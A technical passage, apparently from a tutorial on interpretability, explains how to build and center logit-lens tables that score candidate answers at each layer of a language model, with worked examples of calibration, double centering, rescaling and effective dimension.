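Logits or log-probabilities are the better thing to store, because the analyst can always compute ranks from them later.

### Answers of several tokens

Full answers usually have several tokens. In TRACE, Ranade runs the model once for each candidate, on the question followed by that candidate. The vector before each answer token has access to the question and the earlier answer tokens, but not to the token it has to predict. If candidate $i$ consists of the tokens $v_{i,1},\dots,v_{i,m_i}$, and $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ at the position just before token $t$, the score is

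$$s_{\ell,i}=\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{t=1}^{m_i}\log\Big[\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell,t})\big)\Big]_{v_{i,t}}.$$

The score is the average log-probability that the lens gives to the candidate's tokens at that layer. Raw logits won't work here because the difference between a logit and its log-probability varies by position, so it no longer cancels when comparing candidates.

Each candidate's score is the average of its tokens' log-probabilities, because a sum would favor short answers. Every log-probability is zero or negative, so adding a token can never raise the sum. Suppose the lens gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2, "New" 0.1, and "York" after "New" 0.9. The sum is about −1.61 for "Paris" and −2.41 for "New York", so "Paris" ranks higher. The average for "New York" is about −1.20, which ranks it above "Paris".

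| Answer | Log-probabilities | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | −1.61 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| New York | −2.30, −0.11 | −2.41 | −1.20 |

"Paris" has the higher sum and is more than twice as probable (0.2 against 0.09), but "New York" has the higher mean because "York" is easy to guess after "New". *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) rejects the mean because the mean "trades a bias toward short options for a bias toward predictable ones". The three scoring rules the paper compares chose the same option only about 60% of the time.

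One can also divide by the number of characters, which Qian and colleagues test, or by the number of bytes, which *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, describes and a widely used evaluation library offers. Both make the score depend less on how the tokenizer splits a word. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), on models that take images as well as text, divides by the length raised to an adjustable power. This helped when the shorter option was correct and hurt when the longer one was, with little or no gain on average. The paper also traces the length bias to the late layers. If that holds for text models too, a length bias could look like a late change of preference.

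### Common words and shared beginnings

Length normalization does nothing about the head start that common words have. The usual correction subtracts the candidate's log-probability without the question:

$$\log P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})-\log P(\text{answer}).$$

This is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much the question raises the answer's probability. An older remedy, by Zhao and colleagues (2021), estimates the bias from a content-free input, such as "N/A", and adjusts the label scores. According to *The Hard Decision Layer*, this recovered up to 30 points of accuracy.

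*Consistency Without Alignment* first used a neutral baseline prompt without a list of options, but later called it wrong because a model's preferences among the options depend on seeing a list and on how many options the list contains. A score table would also need a separate baseline for each layer, since the lens's bias differs from layer to layer. TRACE's layer scores do not include this correction.

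Some studies avoid the question of length by scoring only the first token, as Rana does in the lens readings. Rana repeated the main analyses on the 1,071 prompts (of 2,500) whose forbidden word was a single token in its preferred spelling, and the results held. But Rana followed only one word per prompt. In a table of several answers, scoring only the first token would give "New York" and "New Delhi" identical rows.

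Scoring every token separates them, but taking the mean creates a problem if the answers differ in length. Suppose a two-token answer and a three-token answer begin with the same token, and that token's log-probability rises from −9 to −3 between two layers while nothing else changes. The shorter answer's mean rises by 3 and the longer one's by only 2, so the shorter answer gains ground even though the only change is in a token they share. To avoid this, one can plot each token's log-probability separately or choose candidates with the same number of tokens.

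### Which layers to keep

A full table has $L+1$ columns, but analysts usually drop the embedding column. GPT-2 and many other models have tied weights, meaning that they use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. For these models, the embedding column compares the input token's vector with the vectors of all tokens, and the best match is usually the input token itself. For the prompt "The correct option is: (", the top token would be the parenthesis.

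The column would be of little use even with separate matrices. Attention has not run yet, so the vector depends only on the token at that position (and, in GPT-2, on the position itself). Two questions that end in the same token would get the same first-token scores. Ranade measures the table's effective dimension without the embedding, using layers from the middle of the model to just before the output. One of TRACE's correction rules still falls back on the embedding scores.

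The last column can be used to check the code, even if the later analysis leaves it out, because its scores must match the model's real output. One easy mistake is to normalize the final vector twice. Some software returns this vector already normalized, so a lens that normalizes it again applies the learned factors a second time. The first version of Rana's study contained this error, which distorts only the last column and could be mistaken for a late change in the candidates' relative scores. The corrected version checks the match for every prompt.

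The comparison should use the same run of the model. Rana worked with 16-bit numbers and found that evaluating a prompt in a different batch changed next-token probabilities by a median of 0.003, but by 0.18 in one case. Storing the model in 8 bits can make this worse. Abbas and colleagues found that rearranging the batches changed between 0.8% and 6.4% of a model's choices on HaluEval with the 8-bit method they tested, compared with at most 0.6% in 16 bits. Each full answer needs its own run, so this noise can differ between rows of the same table. When candidates have close scores, it is worth rerunning them at higher precision.

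### What the table costs

Each extra layer requires one more unembedding for every answer token. In the smallest GPT-2, each unembedding takes 38.6 million multiplications, one for each entry in the unembedding matrix. Reading the embedding and the 11 layers before the last adds about 463 million multiplications per token, roughly five times as many as the 12 layers require. If only the logits of four letters are needed, using just those four rows of the matrix avoids nearly all of this work. Log-probabilities require the full matrix because the softmax sums over the whole vocabulary.

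The relative overhead is lower in large models, where the layers account for more of the computation. Across 15 models, Ranade reports that TRACE took between 1.33 and 3.42 times as long as ordinary scoring of the same candidates. The average was 2.27 times, or 0.59 seconds more per question. These times include TRACE's later steps, but the extra unembeddings account for most of the overhead. With at most 13 candidates and 81 layer readings, the finished table takes up only a few kilobytes, provided the program discards each layer's full set of vocabulary scores after use.

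### A raw table

Here is an invented table for three single-token candidates, with logits at four layers:

| Candidate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 15 | 22 |
| B | 0 | 7 | 11 | 10 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Mean | 2 | 5 | 9 | 12 |

Comparisons within a column accurately describe the lens readings. A leads at every layer. Its lead over B is 6, then 2, then 4, then 12, so B is closest at layer 2 and furthest behind at the end. In the lens's probabilities, a gap of 6 makes A about 400 times as likely as B, and a gap of 2 makes it about 7 times as likely. Ranks would not show how the gap changes from layer 2 on, since A is always first and B is second at each of those layers.

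The table doesn't show whether A was ever a likely answer, because a token outside the table may have scored 30. It also doesn't show whether A's early lead comes from the question or from the lens's own bias.

Comparisons along a row are the least reliable, because only the differences between candidates within a layer count. A rising score is not by itself evidence for a candidate, since all three end higher than they began and the mean rises at every step, from 2 to 12 overall. C's rise from 1 to 4 in the last step is not evidence of late support, because the mean also rises by 3 and C falls further behind A. A's rise from 6 to 9 is no larger than the mean's, and B closes most of its gap with A over the same layers.

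## Centering the trajectories: what each method removes

Centering subtracts a baseline from every score to remove shared movements, such as the rise common to A, B and C in the raw table. The baseline can be the candidates' average at a layer, a candidate's own average over the layers, a rival's score, or the same answer's score on another prompt. Different baselines can make the same scores look very different. In one table below, the leading answer seems to change from C to B to A across the layers, although A has the highest raw score at every layer.

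### Candidate centering

Write $s_{i,\ell}$ for the score of candidate $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $n$ for the number of candidates. Candidate centering subtracts the mean of each column:

$$x_{i,\ell}=s_{i,\ell}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_{j,\ell}.$$

This is safe because adding a constant $c$ to every score at a layer has no effect on the softmax:

$$\frac{e^{s_i+c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j+c}}=\frac{e^{c}\,e^{s_i}}{e^{c}\sum_j e^{s_j}}=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

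The order of the candidates doesn't change either. Ranade centers the scores in TRACE because one candidate can overtake another only by moving relative to it.

The column means of the raw table are 2, 5, 9 and 12. Subtracting them gives:

| Candidate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| B | −2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| C | −2 | −6 | −8 | −8 |

After centering, A still leads at every layer and the gaps between candidates are unchanged, but the rows are easier to interpret. C's rise in the last step disappears because it matched the rise in the mean. B's centered score falls by 4 in that step, compared with 1 for its raw score.

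A's score of 4 at both of the first two layers is easy to misread. It looks as if nothing happened, yet B closed most of its gap with A over that step. A centered score equals the candidate's average lead over all the candidates, counting its lead over itself as zero:

$$x_{i,\ell}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_{i,\ell}-s_{j,\ell}\right).$$

At layer 1, A leads both B and C by 6. Counting A's lead of 0 over itself, its average lead is 4. At layer 2, A leads B by 2 and C by 10, and the average of 0, 2 and 10 is also 4. B has gained 4 on A and C has lost 4, so the two changes cancel out in A's row.

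The choice of candidates also affects every centered score. If the analyst adds a fourth candidate, D, that scores −12 at layer 4, the mean there drops from 12 to 6. B's centered score rises from −2 to 4, although B hasn't gained on A or C. One absurd candidate can lift all the others above zero. The gaps between the original candidates stay the same, so they are safer to report than the sign of a single centered score.

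With two candidates, one row is the negative of the other, and each score is plus or minus half the gap. For the iPhone prompts, the centered table would contain only one trajectory's worth of information, the lead of "Google" over "Apple". With one candidate, the centered score is always zero. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, encounter this case in game-playing networks, whose scores they center over the legal moves. A position with only one legal move has no relative scores to study.

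Candidate centering removes the candidates' mean score at each layer, which is worth keeping in a separate row. If the scores are log-probabilities and the mean rises from −12 to −2, the candidates as a group have gained probability relative to the rest of the vocabulary. The centered table would look the same whether or not that had happened.

### Logits, log-probabilities and longer answers

For single-token candidates at one position, it makes no difference whether the analyst centers logits or log-probabilities. A log-probability is the logit minus the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, which sums over the whole vocabulary:

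$$\log p_{i,\ell}=z_{i,\ell}-\log Z_\ell,\qquad Z_\ell=\sum_{v}e^{z_{v,\ell}}.$$

Every candidate at that layer has the same $\log Z_\ell$, so it is also part of their mean and cancels:

$$\log p_{i,\ell}-\frac1n\sum_j\log p_{j,\ell}=z_{i,\ell}-\frac1n\sum_j z_{j,\ell}.$$

For answers of several tokens, the cancellation fails. The score of a candidate with $m_i$ tokens is

$$s_{i,\ell}=\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{t=1}^{m_i}\left(z_{i,t,\ell}-\log Z_{i,t,\ell}\right),$$

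and each $Z$ now belongs to one position in one candidate's run. The candidates share the position before the first token. After that, the model has read "New" in one run and "San" in another, so the vectors and denominators differ. Even the shared first term fails to cancel if the answers have different lengths, because each candidate divides it by its own $m_i$.

The invented numbers below show that the two kinds of score can even disagree about the winner:

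| Answer | Logits | $\log Z$ | Mean logit | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 10, 14 | 12.3, 14.1 | 12 | −1.2 |
| San Francisco | 9, 17 | 12.3, 17.5 | 13 | −1.9 |

"San Francisco" has a higher mean logit than "New York" only because all the logits are larger at the position after "San". After centering, "San Francisco" leads by 1 on mean logits, but "New York" leads by 0.7 on mean log-probabilities. The log-probabilities are the right choice because they score each token relative to the other tokens at the same position.

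### The centered log-ratio

Statisticians had a version of candidate centering long before language models. Geologists often know a rock only by the percentages of its minerals, and since these add up to 100%, one mineral's share can't rise unless another's falls. Ordinary correlations between such shares are misleading. In the 1980s the statistician John Aitchison developed methods that use logarithms of ratios instead, a field now known as compositional data analysis. One of them, the centered log-ratio, compares each share with the geometric mean of all the shares:

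$$\mathrm{clr}_i=\log\frac{p_i}{(p_1p_2\cdots p_n)^{1/n}}=\log p_i-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p_j.$$

The right-hand side is candidate centering applied to log-probabilities. A's centered score of 4 at layer 1 therefore means that A is $e^4$, or about 55, times as probable as the geometric mean of the three candidates. Rescaling the candidates' probabilities to add up to 100% first would not change the centered scores, because it multiplies all the probabilities by the same factor.

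The weaknesses carry over too. Dropping one share from the data changes the geometric mean, even though the ratio between any two remaining shares stays the same. This is why B's centered score changed when D joined the table. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so a program that rounds tiny probabilities to zero before taking logarithms will fail on unlikely candidates. Computing log-probabilities directly from the logits avoids this. For answers of several tokens, the ratios compare average probabilities per token, not the probabilities of whole answers.

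### Subtracting one reference candidate

If the analyst cares about one particular rival, that rival's score can replace the mean:

$$r_{i,\ell}=s_{i,\ell}-s_{k,\ell},$$

where $k$ is the reference candidate. This removes the same shared rise. With B as the reference, B's row is zero throughout, A's is 6, 2, 4 and 12, and C's is 0, −8, −10 and −6. A's row is now its lead over B, with no averaging over other candidates, and adding D to the table would not change it. In compositional statistics this is the additive log-ratio.

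The drawback is that anything peculiar to the reference appears in all the other rows with its sign reversed. C's apparent recovery in the last step, from −10 to −6, happens because B fell behind the mean while C only kept pace with it. If B's reading at one layer is noisy, all the other rows will jump together at that layer, and the jump will look like agreement between them. The effective dimension of the table also depends on which candidate the analyst picks as the reference. This method is therefore useful for plots that compare two answers, such as the correct one and a tempting wrong one, but not for measuring the structure of a whole table.

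Using the strongest rival at each layer as the reference gives the top candidate's margin over the next. This margin is useful, but it isn't a centering method, because the rival can change from layer to layer. For example, a margin of 3 at two neighboring layers could be A's lead over B at the first layer and A's lead over C at the second.

### Layer centering and double centering

Candidate centering works down the columns. Layer centering works along the rows, by subtracting each candidate's mean over the $K$ layers in the table:

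$$y_{i,\ell}=s_{i,\ell}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_{i,k}.$$

Layer centering subtracts each candidate's mean score across layers, which removes any constant advantage, such as a common word's consistently higher score. The row means of the raw table are 13 for A, 7 for B and 1 for C, so A becomes −7, −4, 2, 9, B becomes −7, 0, 4, 3, and C becomes −1, −2, 0, 3. All three still rise overall, because layer centering doesn't change the differences between layers, including the rise they share. It also gives different results for logits and log-probabilities, since $\log Z_\ell$ varies from layer to layer. Layer centering is therefore rarely useful alone.

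Double centering removes both kinds of mean. The overall mean has to go back in once, because the two subtractions remove it twice:

$$d_{i,\ell}=s_{i,\ell}-\bar s_{i,\cdot}-\bar s_{\cdot,\ell}+\bar s,$$

where $\bar s_{i,\cdot}$ is the row mean, $\bar s_{\cdot,\ell}$ the column mean and $\bar s$ the overall mean. The order of the two steps doesn't matter. Starting from the candidate-centered table, whose row means are 6, 0 and −6, the result is:

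| Candidate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| B | −2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| C | 4 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

In a double-centered table, the largest entry in a column marks the candidate furthest above its own average, which may not be the leader. The largest entry now belongs to C at layer 1, to B at layers 2 and 3, and to A at layer 4, although A led at every layer. At layer 1, C was 6 points behind A, and its entry of 4 means only that it was less far behind than usual. An analyst who mistook the largest entries for the leaders would report that the top candidate changed twice.

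Changes of sign can mislead in the same way. Every row of the table sums to zero, so a candidate whose lead grows steadily will always start below zero and end above it. A's move from −2 to 4 means only that its candidate-centered score grew by 6, whether from 1 to 7 or from 100 to 106. Where the sign changes also depends on which layers the analyst includes, since dropping the early ones raises A's average.

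An error analysis in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) makes precise what double centering can clean up. The paper compares 1,018 language models by the log-probabilities they give to 10,000 texts, in a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each text. It splits the error in any entry into four parts:

$$\epsilon_{is}=a+b_i+c_s+d_{is}.$$

Here $a$ is constant, $b_i$ depends only on the row, $c_s$ only on the column, and $d_{is}$ is what remains for that combination of row and column. Double centering removes $a$, $b_i$ and $c_s$ exactly and leaves $d_{is}$ unchanged.

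With candidates as rows and layers as columns, $b_i$ could be a common word's constant advantage across layers, and $c_s$ the rise that all candidates share. Double centering removes both, but it can't fully remove the logit lens's bias. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens can be biased toward a token at one layer and not at another. An offset that depends on both the token and the layer is partly a $d$ term, which double centering leaves in the scores.

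The paper also keeps the row means that centering removes, because a model's mean log-probability is one measure of how good the model is. The means of a candidate table are worth keeping too, because the double-centered table alone doesn't show that A was ahead. Adding the means back to the double-centered entries recovers the whole raw table. For example, A's raw score at layer 4 is the overall mean of 7, plus 6 for A's average advantage, plus 5 for the layer, plus the double-centered entry of 4, which gives 22.

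### Subtracting a content-free prompt

Double centering removes a candidate's entire average advantage, including any real support from the question. Removing only the advantage the candidate would have without the question requires a second prompt.

This is the idea behind contextual calibration, which Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) developed for GPT-3's outputs in *Calibrate Before Use*. In one example, the prompt contains a negative film review and a positive one, each labeled, and then a new review for the model to label. They replaced the new review with "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

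The correction divides each label's probability by that label's probability on the content-free prompt. Suppose a real review gets 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative". Dividing by the content-free probabilities, 0.618 and 0.382, gives 0.97 and 1.05. The corrected answer is "Negative" because "Positive" is less probable with the review than without it.

Division becomes subtraction after taking logarithms, so the same correction for a score table is

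$$k_{i,\ell}=s_{i,\ell}(\text{question})-s_{i,\ell}(\text{content-free}).$$

Zhao and colleagues also tried subtracting the probabilities themselves. Subtraction was more accurate when the model could answer with any token in its vocabulary, while division was more accurate when the model chose from a fixed set of labels, the case closer to a candidate table.

They traced the bias to three tendencies: GPT-3 was more likely to give answers that appeared often in the prompt, answers near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training data. On a dataset with equal numbers of texts on each of 14 topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The combined effect was usually a simple shift in the model's probabilities, which subtraction can correct. For one prompt, classifying a review as positive only when the model gave "positive" a probability above 68%, instead of 50%,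 would have given 94% accuracy. But the shift depended on the examples in the prompt, their order and the format, so the content-free prompt has to keep all of these and change only the question.

The correction can change the shape of a trajectory completely. Suppose a content-free prompt gives A a score of 7 and B and C a score of 1 at all four layers. Subtracting these scores and then centering over the candidates gives:

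| Candidate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −4 | −6 | −6 |

After centering, the three candidates tie at layer 1, B leads at layers 2 and 3, and A leads only at layer 4. A's early lead in the raw table came from a 6-point head start unrelated to the question.

Both tables are accurate, and the choice between them depends on where the head start comes from. If it comes from the lens, the calibrated table is closer to what the model is doing. If the model itself is biased toward A, that bias helps decide its answer, and removing it would hide part of the cause. At the last layer the lens gives the model's real output, so any head start there must be the model's own. Calibration removes it anyway, so a calibrated trajectory can end with a different answer from the model's, as the film review shows. The analyst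 should check the raw last column before reporting which answer the model chose.

Applying this correction at every layer can remove an offset that depends on both the token and the layer, which double centering can't do. How well it works depends on how closely the baseline matches the bias on the real question, and a prompt with no content is surprisingly hard to find.

### When the content-free prompt has content

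*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that calibration with "N/A" fails on QNLI, a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. Replacing both texts with "N/A" makes them identical, and the match apparently biased the model, a version of Google's PaLM 2, toward "entailment", the label for a sentence that answers the question. Subtracting the scores from this input shifts predictions on real questions in the wrong direction. A later variant, which averages scores over 20 strings of random words from the same kind of text, also failed on QNLI. Zhou and colleagues suspect that accidental relations in the strings biased the model, and they expect the same problem in other tasks that compare two texts, such as detecting paraphrases.

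Zhao and colleagues averaged three content-free inputs ("N/A", a mask marker and an empty string), which protects against the quirks of any one of them. Averaging doesn't help if all three inputs repeat the same text on both sides of a comparison.

The alternative in *Batch Calibration* uses real questions as the baseline. For a batch of $M$ questions, it subtracts each answer's mean score over the batch. Extended to layers, the formula is

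$$g^{(q)}_{i,\ell}=s^{(q)}_{i,\ell}-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}s^{(m)}_{i,\ell},$$

where $q$ is the question of interest. The method needs no extra prompts and no correct answers, and it can update the mean as new questions arrive. With one labeled example in each prompt, it had the highest average accuracy of the calibration methods that Zhou and colleagues compared on 13 classification tasks.

They tested final outputs, but the extension suits trajectories well. A token that gets a high lens score at layer 8 on every question has a high mean at that layer, and subtracting the mean removes this advantage. The candidates must be the same for all the questions, though, as with "yes" and "no" or the letters A to D. If they are city names for one question and chemical elements for the next, the questions share no candidates whose scores can be averaged.

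Subtracting the mean also removes some signal. If 90% of the questions in the batch have the answer "yes", then "yes" will have a high mean because it is usually correct, and subtracting that mean will lower its score relative to other answers on every question. A batch with roughly equal numbers of each answer avoids this, but assembling one requires knowing the answers.

### Centering over the whole vocabulary

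Some interpretability software centers the unembedding matrix when it loads a model. It subtracts the average row from every row:

$$\widetilde W_U=W_U-\frac{1}{V}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}W_U,$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. For any vector, each logit then drops by the mean logit of the whole vocabulary:

$$\widetilde z_{i,\ell}=z_{i,\ell}-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}z_{v,\ell}.$$

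If the unembedding also adds a constant for each token, those constants need to be centered in the same way. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) defines its scores equivalently, by taking log-probabilities and subtracting their average over all tokens in each context.

Centering the unembedding subtracts the same amount from every candidate's logit at a given layer, so candidate centering afterwards gives the same result with or without it. It also leaves log-probabilities unchanged, because the softmax output stays the same when all logits shift equally.

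Vocabulary centering matters when someone plots logits for one token, or for a few tokens without centering over them. It removes the rise common to all tokens but keeps any rise that only the candidates share, so it can show whether the candidates are gaining as a group. However, the baseline is the average of tens of thousands of tokens, most of them irrelevant to the question, and it can move for reasons unrelated to the answers. The mean log-probability of the candidates is easier to interpret because it compares them with the tokens that have a real chance of being predicted.

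### Rescaling the layers

Subtraction can't correct a difference in scale between layers. The sum of squares in the candidate-centered table is 24 at layer 1, 56 at layer 2, 104 at layer 3 and 168 at layer 4. The last layer accounts for 48% of the total and the first for 7%. Any measure that uses squared scores, such as the effective dimension, will mostly describe the late layers.

Xiao and Wilson give an example of how strong this effect can be. If a model's output step multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first direction adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error as an equal error in the second.

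To give all layers equal weight, one can divide each centered column by its length:

$$u_{i,\ell}=\frac{x_{i,\ell}}{\sqrt{\sum_j x_{j,\ell}^2}}.$$

Layer 1 then becomes 0.82, −0.41, −0.41, and layer 4 becomes 0.77, −0.15, −0.62. The divisor is positive, so the candidates stay in the same order within each layer, but their probabilities change because the softmax of the rescaled scores is much flatter.

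The rescaled table no longer shows how far the top candidate is ahead at each layer. A layer where the candidates differ by 0.01, which may be just noise, gets the same weight as one where they differ by 10. If all the candidates tie, the formula divides by zero. A milder version divides each layer's scores by their typical length over many questions, so unusually small differences on one question stay small.

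Whether rescaling helps depends on why the late scores are larger, and experiments by Xiao and Wilson suggest there is no general rule. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into a small number of features, on artificial data with known features. Some autoencoders received scores with the output step's unequal scaling, and others received scores without it. Removing the scaling raised the recovery score from 0.50 to 0.84 when the features came from the unscaled space, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 when they came from the scaled space.

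They rescaled directions at a model's output, but the same reasoning applies to layers. Rescaling discards information if late scores are larger because the model has accumulated more evidence, but it corrects an artifact if the lens merely produces larger numbers there. Ranade leaves the layers unscaled and excludes the last one when measuring the effective dimension. This exclusion keeps the largest scores from dominating but doesn't equalize the rest.

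The subtractions can be done in either order, but the position of the rescaling matters. It should come after candidate centering, because otherwise the shared offset would inflate a column's length, and before layer centering, because dividing the columns by different amounts would undo the zero row means.

### Does centering matter in practice?

Two studies of other kinds of matrix reach nearly opposite conclusions about centering. Larson (2026), in *The Rank the Task Demands*, calls it essential. He trained networks with under a million parameters to track a sequence of moves, such as rotations of a cube. Each network stores its result in one matrix, $Z$. The target matrix has one block for the overall rotation and, in part of the study, another block that never changes. Larson looks at how $Z$ varies over many sequences to find the directions that hold the rotation.

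Without centering, this fails because the target matrices are orthogonal. $ZZ^{\top}$ is therefore the identity matrix for every sequence, and so is its average. All directions then look equally important, so the rotation's block can't be distinguished from the constant one. Subtracting the mean of $Z$ removes the constant block, which equals its own average, and leaves the rotations, which average to zero. Larson tested both versions on the same data from a flawless synthetic model, which should score close to 1. The score was 0.705 without centering and 0.9996 with it.

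Golowich and colleagues, by contrast, center because their theory requires it, and remark in passing that centering makes no large difference empirically. Their matrices contain the final outputs of language models such as OLMo, Llama and Gemma. Each row corresponds to the beginning of a text, and each column to a continuation paired with a possible next token. Some matrices have thousands of rows.

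The size of the matrices probably explains much of the disagreement. If the average log-probability over the vocabulary is about the same in every context, it adds roughly one pattern to the matrix, which hardly matters in an analysis that considers up to 500. When Golowich and colleagues measure how quickly the strength of the patterns falls off, they also leave out the strongest pattern, which would contain most of a shared offset. In Larson's matrices, which have only four to seven rows, the constant block takes up two dimensions, and the uncentered method cannot exclude it.

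A candidate table is closer in size to Larson's case, since three or four rows leave little room for an irrelevant pattern. In the invented example, the effective dimension is 1.05 for the raw scores, 1.15 after candidate centering and 1.88 after double centering, so the choice of method changes it more than a modest difference between two questions would. But Larson averages over sequences, which is more like subtracting a mean over many questions than a mean over candidates, and neither study examines scores across layers. The algebra of the softmax justifies candidate centering without either result. No such argument supports double centering or rescaling, so analysts who use them should also report results without them.

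### Choosing a method

Candidate centering is the best default because it removes only what cannot affect how the candidates compare with each other. The other methods are for narrower questions, and most work best when combined with candidate centering.

| Question | Method | What to keep or check |
|---|---|---|
| Which candidate leads at each layer, and by how much? | Candidate centering | The column means; for answers of several tokens, use log-probabilities |
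| When does one answer overtake a particular rival? | Subtract the rival's score | Whether a jump in every row comes from the rival |
| When is a candidate stronger than its own average? | Double centering | The row means, since the largest entry may not be the leader |
| How much does this question favor an answer, apart from any head start? | Subtract a content-free prompt's scores at each layer, then center over the candidates | Several content-free prompts; the raw last column |
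| How does this question differ from others with the same answer options? | Subtract each answer's mean over many questions, then center over the candidates | Whether the batch has similar numbers of each answer |
| Are the candidates gaining as a group? | Mean log-probability of the candidates, or vocabulary-centered logits | The individual candidates, which may move in opposite directions |
| Do the early layers show the same pattern as the late ones? | Candidate centering, then rescaling | The original column lengths, to spot layers that are mostly noise |

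## Measuring how many directions the scores move in

The effective dimension is a smooth count of a table's independent patterns. It is calculated from the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a table into pieces of rank one. For the invented table of A, B and C, the effective dimension is 1.05 before centering, 1.15 after candidate centering and 1.88 after double centering.

### Splitting a table into patterns

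Any table $X$ with a row per candidate and a column per layer is a sum of the form

$$X=\sum_{k=1}^{r}\sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top},$$

where $r$ is the table's rank. The vector $u_k$ has one entry per candidate and describes a pattern of preferences. The vector $v_k$ has one entry per layer and gives that pattern's strength and sign at each depth. Both have length 1, so the positive number $\sigma_k$, the singular value, carries the size of the piece. Different patterns are at right angles to each other, and so are their layer vectors.

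The candidate-centered table from the invented example splits neatly enough to do by hand:

| Pattern over A, B, C | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, −1) | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| (1, −2, 1) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The scores at layer 4 are 10, −2 and −8, which equal 9 times (1, 0, −1) plus (1, −2, 1). The pattern (1, 0, −1) represents A's lead over C, and its multipliers grow steadily because that lead keeps growing. The pattern (1, −2, 1) represents B's position relative to the midpoint of A and C. B is above the midpoint at layers 2 and 3 and below it at layers 1 and 4.

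The squared singular value of each piece is the squared length of its pattern times the sum of the pattern's squared multipliers. For the A–C pattern that is 2 × 164 = 328, and for the B pattern 6 × 4 = 24. The singular values are therefore about 18.1 and 4.9. Their squares add up to 352, the sum of the squares of all 12 entries in the table.

The SVD's patterns account for as much of the squared scores as possible. No rank-one table comes closer to $X$ in total squared error than the piece with the largest singular value. Because the patterns are chosen only for how well they fit the scores, finding two of them is not evidence that the model has two mechanisms. Patterns in real tables are also rarely this tidy, and if two singular values are nearly equal, a little noise can replace their patterns with mixtures of the two.

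### From singular values to effective dimension

The rank of a table counts every nonzero singular value equally, even one that comes from rounding error. The effective dimension, which Ranade uses in TRACE, weights each direction by its size:

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_k\sigma_k^2\right)^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^4}.$$

This kind of ratio is known as a participation ratio. If $p_k$ is direction $k$'s share of the total squared score, the formula becomes $1/\sum_k p_k^2$. Two equal shares give 2, and three equal shares give 3. In the example the shares are 93.2% and 6.8%, so

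$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{352^2}{328^2+24^2}=1.15.$$

A program can skip the decomposition and use the Gram matrix $C=XX^{\top}$, which contains the product of every pair of candidate rows. The sum of its diagonal is $\sum\sigma_k^2$, and the sum of all its squared entries is $\sum\sigma_k^4$. For the example,

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}168&-8&-160\\-8&16&-8\\-160&-8&168\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal adds up to 352 and the squared entries add up to 108,160, which again gives an effective dimension of 1.15. Multiplying every score by the same nonzero number doesn't change this result. If all candidates tie at every layer, the centered table is zero and the effective dimension is undefined.

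### Bounds

For a candidate-centered table that is not all zeros, Ranade proves that

$$1\le d_{\text{eff}}\le r\le n-1,$$

where $n$ is the number of candidates. The proof takes three short steps. Write $\lambda_k=\sigma_k^2$, so that every $\lambda_k$ is positive.

For the lower bound, expand the square:

$$\Big(\sum_k\lambda_k\Big)^2=\sum_k\lambda_k^2+2\sum_{j<k}\lambda_j\lambda_k.$$

The last sum can't be negative, so the numerator of $d_{\text{eff}}$ is at least as large as the denominator. The two are equal only if there is a single $\lambda$, so $d_{\text{eff}}=1$ exactly when the table has rank one.

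For the upper bound, let $\bar\lambda$ be the average of the $r$ values. Squared distances from an average can't add up to less than zero:

$$0\le\sum_k(\lambda_k-\bar\lambda)^2=\sum_k\lambda_k^2-\frac1r\Big(\sum_k\lambda_k\Big)^2.$$

Rearranging gives $d_{\text{eff}}\le r$, with equality when all directions are equally strong.

Every column of a candidate-centered table sums to zero, so any $n-1$ of its $n$ entries determine the last one. The columns therefore contain at most $n-1$ independent patterns. For a question with four options, the scores can move in at most three directions, and reaching three requires at least three layers.

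With two candidates, the lower and upper bounds are both 1, so the table's effective dimension is always exactly 1. The gap between the "Apple" and "Google" scores could widen, shrink or change sign at every layer, and the value would still be 1.

### Why the three values differ

In the raw table, one direction accounts for 97% of the squared scores, which is why the raw value is only 1.05. This direction weights A, B and C roughly 9 to 5 to 1, all with the same sign, because it combines the rise that all three share with the preference for A. Candidate centering removes the shared rise and leaves the two patterns above.

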